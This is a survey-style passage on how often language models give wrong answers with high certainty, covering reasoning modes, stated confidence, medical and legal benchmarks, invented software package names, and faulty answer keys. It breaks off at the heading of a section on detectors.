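Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They are usually also trained differently from ordinary models, so comparing the two kinds can't isolate the effect of the steps. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3 8B and 32B, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off while keeping the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

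Each model answered every problem eight times at temperature 0.6. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this collision index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

For example, if five of the eight samples are wrong, with three giving 12, one giving 15 and one giving 20, then C = (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.30. The table shows the average over all problems with at least two wrong samples. The first three datasets contain open-answer mathematics problems, and the other two are multiple-choice.

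| Dataset | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different sets of problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 117 problems without reasoning and on only 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index still rose in all nine usable comparisons, by a median of 0.124. The tenth, AMC at 32B, had only seven such problems, so its large jump in the table is not reliable.

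This is good evidence that reasoning concentrates errors, at least in Qwen3 and on these problems. It doesn't mean users will see more repeated errors. On average, the fraction of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The index typically rose proportionally much less than this fraction fell, so repeated errors probably became rarer as a share of all answers.

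In the same table, with reasoning off, wrong answers matched slightly less often at 32B than at 8B on all five datasets. The larger model fails on a harder set of problems, which may explain the difference, but the result doesn't suggest that errors always become more repetitive as models grow. Tan and colleagues' finding on factual questions may not extend to mathematics.

Asking an ordinary model to reason can lower the share of errors that are high-agreement. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 59% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers on GPQA were high-agreement with or without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, but the prompt reduced the error rate among them from 39% to 28%. High-agreement errors fell from about 48% to 39% of all errors. This doesn't contradict Althoubi, whose collision index ignores correct samples. A problem with six correct answers and two matching wrong ones has an index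 of 1, although its majority answer is correct.

Reasoning can also change how token probability relates to accuracy. For the 8B model, Althoubi found that a higher probability for the final answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong answer with reasoning on. Using one token-probability threshold for both modes would therefore count two quite different groups of errors.

### Stated confidence in commercial models

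Much of the 2026 evidence on large commercial models is about stated confidence. In July, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, each at a low and a high reasoning setting, on 2,925 questions. Each question gives a description that fits two scientists and a fact that rules out one of them, and the model has to identify which one is meant. In one example, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the deciding fact is that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

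The paper gives only average confidence, but an average can set a minimum for the share of confident errors. If a share s of wrong answers has a stated confidence above 80, the average can be at most 100s + 80(1 − s), so s must be at least (average − 80)/20. The last column shows this minimum.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors, % of answers | Average confidence, right | Average confidence, wrong | Minimum % of errors above 80 |
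|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9 | 72.2 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2 | 88.1 | 74.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5 | 97.4 | 76.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1 | 99.2 | 92.6 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8 | 90.8 | 83.6 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3 | 91.1 | 81.4 | 7 |

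The true shares could be much higher than these minimums. A minimum of zero means only that the average is too low to rule out any share. Gemini has the highest minimum share, at 63%, but it made very few errors. Its ranking also needs some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

With more reasoning, average confidence in wrong answers rose for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini and fell slightly for GPT-5.2. The averages can't show whether the models became more confident in the same errors or mainly corrected the less confident ones. The test was also deliberately difficult, requiring models to choose between two similar people, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often they err on ordinary questions.

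More thinking doesn't reliably correct a model's confidence either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after they solve a problem. On TriviaQA, the confidence stated afterward was hardly better calibrated, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was slightly worse. On logic problems, Claude's calibration got substantially worse.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) comes closer to a direct count. It covers models from six companies on agentic question answering, where a model takes several steps to find an answer. In the condition with buried evidence, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence above 80, and 15 (9%) were below 50. Another 14 wrong answers had no numerical confidence. Counting all of those as not confident lowers the share above 80 to 66%.

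However, the 72% depends heavily on how the answers were marked. A provisional review of which answers were really wrong lowered it to about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range. In the condition without buried evidence, 123 of GPT-5.6-sol's answers fell between 90 and 100, with an average confidence of 98.5, and 17% of them were wrong.

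*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) can't supply a prevalence figure for confident errors, because it labels the top quarter of wrong answers on each measure "very high confidence". The overall share is therefore 25% by definition.

### What a closed model makes impossible to measure

When a provider hides token probabilities, nobody outside the company can directly calculate the probability of an answer, its token entropy or the gap between the top two tokens. They also can't use the usual version of P(True) or any version of semantic entropy that weights answers by their probability.

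Outsiders can still use stated confidence and the wording of answers. If the service lets them repeat a question, they can also use sample agreement and the count-based version of semantic entropy, and roughly estimate P(True) from repeated True-or-False answers. But twenty samples are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.99 from 0.999, and a reasoning model has to generate a new chain of reasoning for each sample.

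Xu and colleagues list missing token probabilities as a limitation and say they leave out closed models, but their experiment on voting between models includes one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. High-certainty errors made up 28.7% of its TriviaQA errors and 8.3% of all its answers, similar to the open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and the only closed one in the paper, this result doesn't show how the share has changed since then.

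The settings of a hosted model can be hard to verify. Althoubi describes an earlier attempt by Bahuguna to switch a hosted model's reasoning on and off. The service accepted the instruction but did not apply it, and the output was identical either way. Althoubi therefore used open-weight models. As a result, the best-controlled evidence on reasoning comes from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

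## How the share differs between subjects and kinds of question

Most of the counts so far come from trivia questions, and even there the repeated share differed between TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA. Studies of medicine, law and software often report other measures, such as the error rate among answers given with high certainty or the average confidence in wrong answers. Some of these figures convert easily into a share of errors, but many don't.

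### Common misconceptions

*The Confidence Manifold* sampled five answers to each TruthfulQA question at temperature 0.7. Average semantic entropy was barely higher for wrong answers (0.115, standard deviation 0.142) than for right ones (0.060, standard deviation 0.089), and the two groups overlapped heavily. The analysis doesn't name the model that produced these averages. Across GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60.

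The share of wrong answers that were unanimous is likely to be high, but the average entropies don't establish it. With five samples and the count-based formula, the smallest entropy above zero is 0.50, for a 4/1 split, so an average of 0.115 would mean that at least 77% of the wrong answers were unanimous. But the standard deviation would then have to be at least 0.21, and the reported one is 0.142, so the researchers probably weighted or scaled the entropies in some other way.

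P(True) results show how unusual TruthfulQA is. Qwen2 7B rated right and wrong answers from four datasets, with the same prompt for each. The AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets and 0.48 on TruthfulQA, slightly worse than guessing. Another comparison in the paper gives 0.64 for the same model on TruthfulQA, so the exact figure is uncertain, but even 0.64 is far below the scores on the other three datasets.

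A benchmark selected for shared false beliefs will have a high share of high-certainty errors, partly because of the repetition effect that Xu and colleagues found in their fine-tuning experiment. A popular misconception appears many times in a model's training text, usually in the same form.

The share also depends on which questions are asked, even for the same model. The invented model described earlier made 250 errors on 1,000 questions, 50 of them unanimous. Suppose 60 of the questions concern popular misconceptions, and the model gets 45 of these wrong, 36 of them unanimously. On a benchmark of only those 60 questions, 80% of its errors would be high-certainty, compared with 20% on the full set. A figure from TruthfulQA is therefore a poor estimate of the share in ordinary use.

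### Medicine

The clearest resampling result in medicine is the error rate among certain answers in *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), which sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed for 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions on which the model did little better than guessing, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

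Unanimous errors therefore made up about 8% of all answers on MedQA (0.59 × 0.134). Their share of errors would be about 32% if the model got 25% of all questions wrong, and about 23% if it got 35% wrong.

The same level of agreement between answers is a much more reliable sign of correctness on some questions than on others. A user could reasonably rely on eight matching answers to a MedQA question, at least for low-stakes purposes, but eight matching answers to a MedXpertQA question would be wrong about four times in five.

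Many of these errors also persisted when the researchers retrieved documents that supported other answers, put them in the prompt and let the model answer again. Depending on the test, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones.

Measuring certainty by stated confidence gives much higher shares, as it did for trivia. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* covers four systems and 237 exam questions, and counts a confidence score of 8 or more as high. It includes enough data to calculate all three kinds of prevalence.

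| System | Errors | High-confidence errors | % of errors | % of all answers | Error rate among high-confidence answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 86 | 76 | 88.4 | 32.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 67 | 94.4 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 32 | 30 | 93.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35 | 33 | 94.3 | 13.9 | 14.2 |

GPT-4o and Gemini gave high confidence to almost the same share of their errors, yet a user would meet a high-confidence error more than twice as often with GPT-4o. The shares are high mainly because the systems gave 94–99% of all their answers a confidence score of 8 or more, so they are little evidence of how the systems treat errors in particular.

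Other medical studies also report little difference between models' confidence in right and wrong answers. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, 12 models, most of them now old, had an average stated confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o's confidence was 5.4 points higher on right answers, while Qwen2-7B's was 2 points higher on wrong ones.

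Token probability and repeated answers separate right from wrong answers to medical questions better than stated confidence does. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that models consistently stated a confidence above 80 on MedQA, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high overall, but were often spread over several options when the answer was wrong. Counting by token probability would therefore probably give fewer high-certainty errors than counting by stated confidence.

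In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, the consistency of repeated answers correlated with correctness at 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for GPT-4o, while neither model's stated confidence was associated with correctness. Even with a correlation of 0.68, a sizeable minority of errors could be consistent. Giving the same answer when a question is repeated also doesn't guarantee consistency in general, since many models changed their choices on Med-HALT when the options were shuffled.

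### Law, and questions with few possible answers

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 hard questions from real cases. For each one, the model is given the facts and two parties' competing arguments and must choose which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes gave different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0.

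This measures instability among all answers, right and wrong, so it doesn't give a share of high-certainty errors. It does show that at least some errors on hard legal questions vary, because a model that names one party on one attempt and the other party on another must be wrong part of the time. Temperature 0 should always produce the greedy answer, but on these commercial services it did not make the answers fully repeatable. A study that takes a single answer at temperature 0 may therefore record an error that would disappear on a second attempt.

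Questions with two possible answers also cause a problem for counting, because only one answer is wrong and so all the wrong samples must match. Darshan and colleagues drop any question with a right answer among its three samples, so 100% of the errors on two-answer questions would count as repeated, however uncertain the model was.

The effect weakens with more options but doesn't disappear. If a model chose at random among three wrong options, two wrong answers would match a third of the time, while two random wrong answers to an open question would almost never match. This probably explains part of the gap in Althoubi's results, where wrong answers matched each other far more often on multiple-choice questions than on most of the open mathematics problems. A high repeated share on a medical or legal exam may therefore be partly due to the multiple-choice format.

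### Invented software packages

Programmers rely on packages of code that others have published in a public registry. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. These errors are easier to count than most because researchers can look up each name in the registry and can tell whether two names match by comparing their spelling.

Invented package names are also a security risk, since an attacker can register one and fill the package with malicious code. A name that a model invents every time is much more useful to the attacker than one it invents once.

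In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues counted invented package names in 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code generated by 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% used an invented name. To measure how often the names recurred, they drew 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. This test covered only Python and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B.

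The paper reports that 43% of the invented names came back in all ten runs, 58% in more than one, and 39% in none.

| Runs in which the name came back | % of invented names |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 39 |
| 1 of 10 | 3 |
| 2 to 9 of 10 | 15 |
| 10 of 10 | 43 |

This is roughly a share of errors, because each name came from a single earlier answer. It is probably higher than the share of all distinct invented names that are stable, because a name the model gives every time is more likely to appear in that earlier answer.

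In the distribution of results, 82% of the names are at the two extremes. If the probability of repeating a name were spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of the 11 possible results would have about 9% of the names. The stable names must usually have a probability of being repeated that is close to 1, so the 43% share would probably not fall much further if the researchers ran each prompt 15 or 20 times. This distribution is better evidence of a distinct group of high-certainty errors than a single percentage from three samples would be.

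*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) ran the original prompts on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were of invented packages. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the experiment can't show whether the 43% figure still holds.

Some invented names recur across prompts and models. All five models invented 104 of the 2,282 distinct names (4.6%), and these accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions (42%). Names that recur this often are unlikely to be random slips. However, a name that recurs across thousands of different prompts may not appear every time someone repeats one of them.

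Rust, a programming language used for operating systems and browsers, has a different pattern. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that 22% of the package references in code from six models were invented. Nearly half of these used the name of a real part of Rust's standard library, such as "thread", as if it were a separate package. Of the distinct names of this kind, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented names. Models therefore seem more likely to share a confusion about how a language is organised than to make up the same name.

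Part of the Rust overlap may be a measurement error, though. Five of the ten most common invented names look like real Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as "thashset" for HashSet. The program that extracted the names may have misread tab characters, which would add the same false errors to every model's results.

The rate of invented names in Rust hardly changed with temperature, whereas in Spracklen and colleagues' experiment it rose with temperature, steeply above 1. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's rate stayed between 20.7% and 21.1% up to a temperature of 5, which would change two token probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.57 and 0.43. Some other sampling limit was probably keeping the output close to the most likely tokens, so the flat rate may not mean that most of the Rust errors are the models' most probable choices. Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether repeating a prompt produced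 the same invented name.

### Errors when the needed information is available

Models can also repeat an error when the prompt contains all the data they need, so the problem isn't limited to recalled facts. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models had to pick out the genes that passed a statistical threshold. Their selections were nearly identical from run to run, but some had no genes in common with the correct list. In some of these cases the model returned an empty list, which is easy to repeat. The study doesn't report a share of errors.

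Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, classified errors on four benchmarks by testing whether the model had the knowledge it needed. The benchmarks were ScientistQA (the choice between two scientists described earlier), TriviaQA with retrieved text in the prompt, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and DROP (questions about a passage, often involving arithmetic). The classification is meant to explain detector results that come mainly from Llama 3.1 8B.

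For ScientistQA and TriviaQA, the researchers asked for the relevant facts separately and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. They then assigned each error as follows:

- In a "wrong knowledge" error, the right answer gets less than 25% of the probability shared between the two.
- In a "knowledge deficit" error, it gets between 25% and 75%.
- In a "context distraction" error, it gets more than 75%, but the model answers the original prompt incorrectly in at least five of six new samples.
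- In an "unstable inference" error, it also gets more than 75%, and two to four of the six samples are wrong.

GSM8K and DROP use different tests of knowledge, based on six sampled answers to a simplified version of the problem.

| Class, % of errors | ScientistQA | ScientistQA, known facts only | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 5.4 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
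| Knowledge deficit | 43.0 | 14.6 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Context distraction | 34.7 | 57.0 | 11.2 | 47.1 | 57.0 |
| Unstable inference | 15.3 | 26.1 | 2.4 | 20.0 | 9.8 |
| Unclassified | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 0.6 |

Tong and colleagues warn that the percentages are not strictly comparable between benchmarks, because the knowledge tests and the rules for classifying errors differ. They consider changes within one benchmark cleaner evidence. On ScientistQA, for example, context distraction rises from 34.7% to 57.0% of errors when only questions whose facts the model knows remain. Much of that rise occurs because this selection removes most of the errors caused by missing knowledge.

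The 47.6% for TriviaQA also isn't limited to high-certainty errors. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.05 and a wrong one 0.20, with the rest spread over other answers. The right answer then has only 20% of the two answers' combined probability, so the error counts as wrong knowledge, even though the model would give that wrong answer in only one sample out of five.

Context distraction is closer to a measure of repeated errors. In the last two classes, where the model had the knowledge, it accounts for 69% of errors on ScientistQA, 70% on GSM8K, 82% on TriviaQA and 85% on DROP. The TriviaQA figure is based on only 68 errors.

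These shares are much higher than the 9% to 43% that Simhi and colleagues found for high-certainty errors on known questions, partly because the criterion here is easier to meet. If each sample is wrong with probability 0.80, at least five of six will be wrong 66% of the time. On GSM8K and DROP, the wrong samples don't have to agree. The prompts also differ, since TriviaQA and DROP come with a passage that may mislead the model in the same way every time.

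### Long answers

All the medical, legal and software counts above concern a single choice or a name. A long answer, such as a biography, contains many claims, and a high-certainty error in it would be a false claim that recurs when the model writes the answer again. To measure the share, researchers would have to split each answer into claims, check each one and look for it in the model's other answers to the same question.

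They would also need a rule for missing claims. If one biography gives a false birthplace and the next doesn't mention one, the model has neither repeated the error nor contradicted it. Counting the omission as disagreement would give a lower share of repeated errors than ignoring it would.

The share also depends on whether it is calculated over false claims or whole responses. Suppose a model writes ten biographies, each with four false claims, one of which recurs in every new version. Only 25% of the false claims recur, but 100% of the biographies contain one that does. Pawar and colleagues' 99% for financial summaries is a figure for whole responses, so it doesn't show what share of false claims recur. The shares for short answers don't show this either, because a model can leave out what it is unsure of in a long answer but has to choose an answer to an exam question.

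## How wrong answer keys and strict marking affect the counts

Most of these counts compare a model's answers with an answer key. If the key is wrong, out of date or incomplete, some answers marked wrong are right. These marking mistakes tend to be more common among the apparent high-certainty errors, because models usually give right answers with more certainty than wrong ones.

### How a few faulty questions change the share

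Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and 200 of its answers are wrong according to the key, including 40 that it gave with certainty. If the key is wrong on 20 of the questions (2%), and the model answered those 20 correctly and with certainty, then half of the 40 apparent high-certainty errors are correct answers.

| | By the key | After correcting the key |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 200 | 180 |
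| High-certainty errors | 40 | 20 |
| High-certainty errors, % of errors | 20 | 11 |
| High-certainty errors, % of answers | 4 | 2 |

The correction lowers the overall error count by only a tenth, so a benchmark can measure accuracy well enough and still measure high-certainty errors poorly.

This is the worst case for a 2% fault rate. A wrong answer to a question with a faulty key is still a real error. If the model is right about all 20 questions but uncertain, the correction raises the high-certainty share slightly, to 40 out of 180, or 22%.

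People who audit datasets treat a model's confident disagreement with a label as a sign that the label is wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used a method based on this, called confident learning, to pick labels for human review. Every answer counted as a high-certainty error also confidently contradicts the answer key, so someone has to look up the fact to find out whether the model or the key is wrong.

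### What the prevalence studies checked

Tan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B compare each answer with the key. A manual review of 300 marks turned up one disagreement, so the true rate of disagreement is probably below 2%. Simhi and colleagues required an exact match in *HACK* and found that one of 40 apparent errors was essentially correct. Because the sample is small, the true rate of correct answers among apparent errors could be as high as 13%.

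Darshan and colleagues used software to recheck all of LLaDA's repeated errors for answers close in meaning to the key. They found 4 right answers among 387 errors on TriviaQA, 2 among 404 on HotpotQA and none among 423 on PopQA. A more generous test based on shared words raised these numbers only to 11, 7 and 1.

All of these checks compare answers with the key without testing the key itself. If the key gives the wrong birthplace for an author, a careful human marker who follows it will reject the right answer, just as the software did. Xu and colleagues don't say how they marked the answers.

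The design of *HACK* gives some protection against wrong answer keys. A question counts as known only if the model matches the key six times out of six, and a model that usually gives the right answer to a question will rarely match a wrong key every time. But questions with two right answers can pass this filter. The model can give the listed answer six times and then switch to the other one after a preface, as Gemma did with "biodiversity" and "species richness".

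### Fault rates in published benchmarks

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, audited samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions, such as those with contradictions, missing information or several plausible answers. The table shows some of the results. SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems, TabFact contains statements about tables, and SQuAD 2.0, like DROP, contains questions about passages.

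| Benchmark | Questions | Badly written | Wrong key | Model errors due to these faults, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77 |
| TabFact | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75 |
| SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP | 250 each | 41–86 | 4–6 | 77–91 |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

On SVAMP, 10% of the questions were faulty, but they caused 77% of the apparent errors. Faulty questions can cause such a large share of the errors when models find the other questions easy. These percentages don't apply to tests with many real errors, such as Darshan and colleagues' run on HotpotQA, where the models got 63% to 76% of the questions wrong.

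The fault rates are minimums, because the audit missed any faulty question on which every model matched the key. Auditors also make mistakes. Among 100 questions that an earlier expert audit had also covered, Vendrow and colleagues found one where an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, is closer to the trivia behind most prevalence figures. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), two people had to reach the same answer to each question independently. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and disagreed with the key on 5.6% of them. Half of those disagreements came from real problems with the question, so OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

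That estimate looks too low. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) first cut the set to 1,218 questions, mainly to remove near-duplicates and balance the topics. They then removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and another 44 whose numerical answers differed too much between sources. A 3% fault rate would mean about 130 faulty questions in all of SimpleQA, but they removed 145 from little more than a quarter of it, though they may have applied a stricter standard than OpenAI did.

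These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The score is an F1, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its F1 is close to its plain accuracy. Treating the score as accuracy, Gemini had about 560 apparent errors before the repairs and 446 after them, so about a fifth of its apparent errors came from faulty questions or overly strict marking.

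Nearly half of the improvement came from accepting a range of values for numerical answers. For example, the original marking rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key had 2,111,578.

When developers select questions that models get wrong, they can raise the share of faulty questions. Most SimpleQA questions had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 failed, and Haas and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key, and a model misses all 10 and 30% of the other 990. Keeping only the questions it missed leaves 307 and raises the share with wrong keys from 1% to 3.3%.

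Faulty questions also account for a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. If 2% of the questions were still faulty and both models answered them correctly but were marked wrong, those questions would make up about 4% of the older model's apparent errors and 7% of the newer one's.

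Later benchmarks can inherit these problems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappear in benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many variants. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for hallucination detectors from 17 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA, GSM8K and SVAMP. GPT-4o-mini marks the answers against the datasets' reference answers.

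None of these audits covers TriviaQA, Natural Questions or PopQA, which supplied most of the prevalence figures. They also don't record how certain the models were, so they can't show directly whether faults are more common among high-certainty errors.

Xu and colleagues compared TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other three models all gave the same answer as Llama on 16% of its high-certainty errors (by token probability), compared with 7% of its other errors. This may be a sign of faulty answer keys, but misconceptions shared by the models would produce the same pattern. The high-certainty errors on which all four models agreed make up 1.2% of the questions, so looking up the correct answers would not take long.

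### Questions with several valid answers

Ambiguity seems to be a bigger problem than wrong answer keys. Vendrow and colleagues found 310 badly written questions and only 26 wrong keys across the 14 text benchmarks in their audit. Not all of the 310 were ambiguous, but in the three reading sets most of the problems came from questions so open-ended that it was hard to list every acceptable answer.

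One PopQA question is who composed "Hello", and the answer key gives Masaharu Fukuyama, although many songs have that title. Always naming the composer of a more famous "Hello" would be counted as a high-certainty error, while naming a different composer each time would be counted as a low-certainty error, even if every answer fits some song called "Hello". Ambiguous questions can therefore raise or lower the high-certainty share, depending on whether the model interprets the question the same way each time.

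Strict matching can count acceptable answers as errors, whether high-certainty or low-certainty. Darshan and colleagues marked "Fenn St. Secondary Modern" wrong as the name of a fictional school because the key had "Fenn Street School". The model's answers varied, so this counted as a low-certainty error. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) describes the same problem in entity linking (matching names in a text to the people or things they refer to), where strict scoring can count reasonable labels as completely wrong.

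Some questions become ambiguous over time because a new person can take the office or role they ask about after the answer key is written. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) limits its memory questions to those whose answers don't change and those that specify a date, such as who was US president in 1995.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four strong models to flag suspect items in fact-checking benchmarks, and people then reviewed those items. The study corrected the wrong labels and put the ambiguous items in a separate dataset. A prevalence study could do the same with its high-certainty errors and report their share with and without the ambiguous questions.

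### Marking that is too lenient

Loose marking counts wrong answers as right. For Qwen and Llama, Darshan and colleagues accepted any response that contained a listed answer as a string of letters, ignoring capitalization. Under that rule, "Romania" would pass if the key were "Oman", and so would "Los Angeles, not Chicago" if the key were "Chicago".

Accidental matches like these probably remove varied errors more often than repeated ones. Darshan and colleagues drop a question from the errors if any of its three responses passes. If each distinct wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing by accident, a question with three different wrong answers has a 5.9% chance of being dropped, while a question with the same wrong answer three times has only a 2% chance. Loose marking can therefore lower the number of errors while raising the share of them that are repeated.

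Language models that mark answers can be lenient too. Tan and colleagues' instructions require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but one of their examples accepts 115k when the key is 120k. Haas and colleagues' range for Edinburgh Castle accepts answers that are off by 100,000 visitors, although the question asks for the exact number.

A faulty key can also hide a high-certainty error if the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. This could easily happen when both answers come from a mistake on a popular website. A check of randomly chosen questions, like OpenAI's, can find these cases, but an audit of only the questions models miss can't.

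### Which published shares are most exposed

Faulty answer keys can distort a share most when high-certainty errors make up only a small percentage of all answers. The table shows the worst case for Xu and colleagues' TriviaQA results, assuming that the key is wrong for 2% of questions and that each model answered all of those questions correctly and with high certainty.

| Model | Measure | Reported share of errors, % | High-certainty errors that would be false, % | Corrected share of errors, % |
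|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Token probability | 25.5 | 27 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Token probability | 32.2 | 36 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Token probability | 20.8 | 24 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Token probability | 23.4 | 34 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sample agreement | 20.1 | 34 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Sample agreement | 53.2 | 22 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sample agreement | 32.1 | 16 | 28.6 |
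| Qwen2.5 72B | Sample agreement | 41.9 | 19 | 37.0 |

Correcting for a 2% fault rate removes the small rise from Qwen 7B to Qwen 72B when certainty is measured by token probability. Llama's large rise, measured by agreement, stays almost unchanged, so a 2% fault rate can't explain it.

Faulty keys could also help explain why Tan and colleagues found that the number of self-consistent errors stays level as models grow. Larger models make fewer real mistakes, but they are more likely to answer the questions with faulty keys correctly every time and be marked wrong. If this were the main cause, strong models would make the same apparent errors, because they would all be giving the same right answers. But Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. Even if Llama consistently gave the right answer to only half of the faulty-key questions that Qwen got right, faulty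 keys would account for at most about 19% of Qwen's self-consistent errors, so most of those errors are probably real.

The high-certainty errors in *HACK* are rarer still, at about 0.6% of all TriviaQA questions for Mistral 7B. The six-answer filter protects this count from most wrong keys, but if one question in 500 had a second valid answer that the model gave with certainty, a third of the counted errors would actually be correct answers. Wrong keys affect Darshan and colleagues' repeated shares less because their models made so many errors. The test for whether two answers match affects those shares much more.

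Wrong answer keys and strict marking can greatly distort the error counts of strong commercial models, because these models make few errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only about 3% of the questions about pairs of scientists wrong, so faults in the key or marking on 2% of questions could account for most of its apparent errors. For agentic question answering with buried evidence, a provisional review of the marking cut the share of confident errors from 72% to about 50%.

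The finding that 43% of invented package names appeared in all ten runs doesn't depend on an answer key, because the researchers checked the names against a registry.

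## Detector scores when errors are split by certainty

A detector's overall AUROC combines errors that are easy to find with ones that are hard to find. To separate the two, Tan and colleagues built a pair of test sets for each model and dataset. Every wrong answer was a self-consistent error in one set and varied between samples in the other. The two sets had equal numbers of wrong answers and equal numbers of right ones, so the amount of training data can't explain a difference in scores.

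### Four kinds of detector

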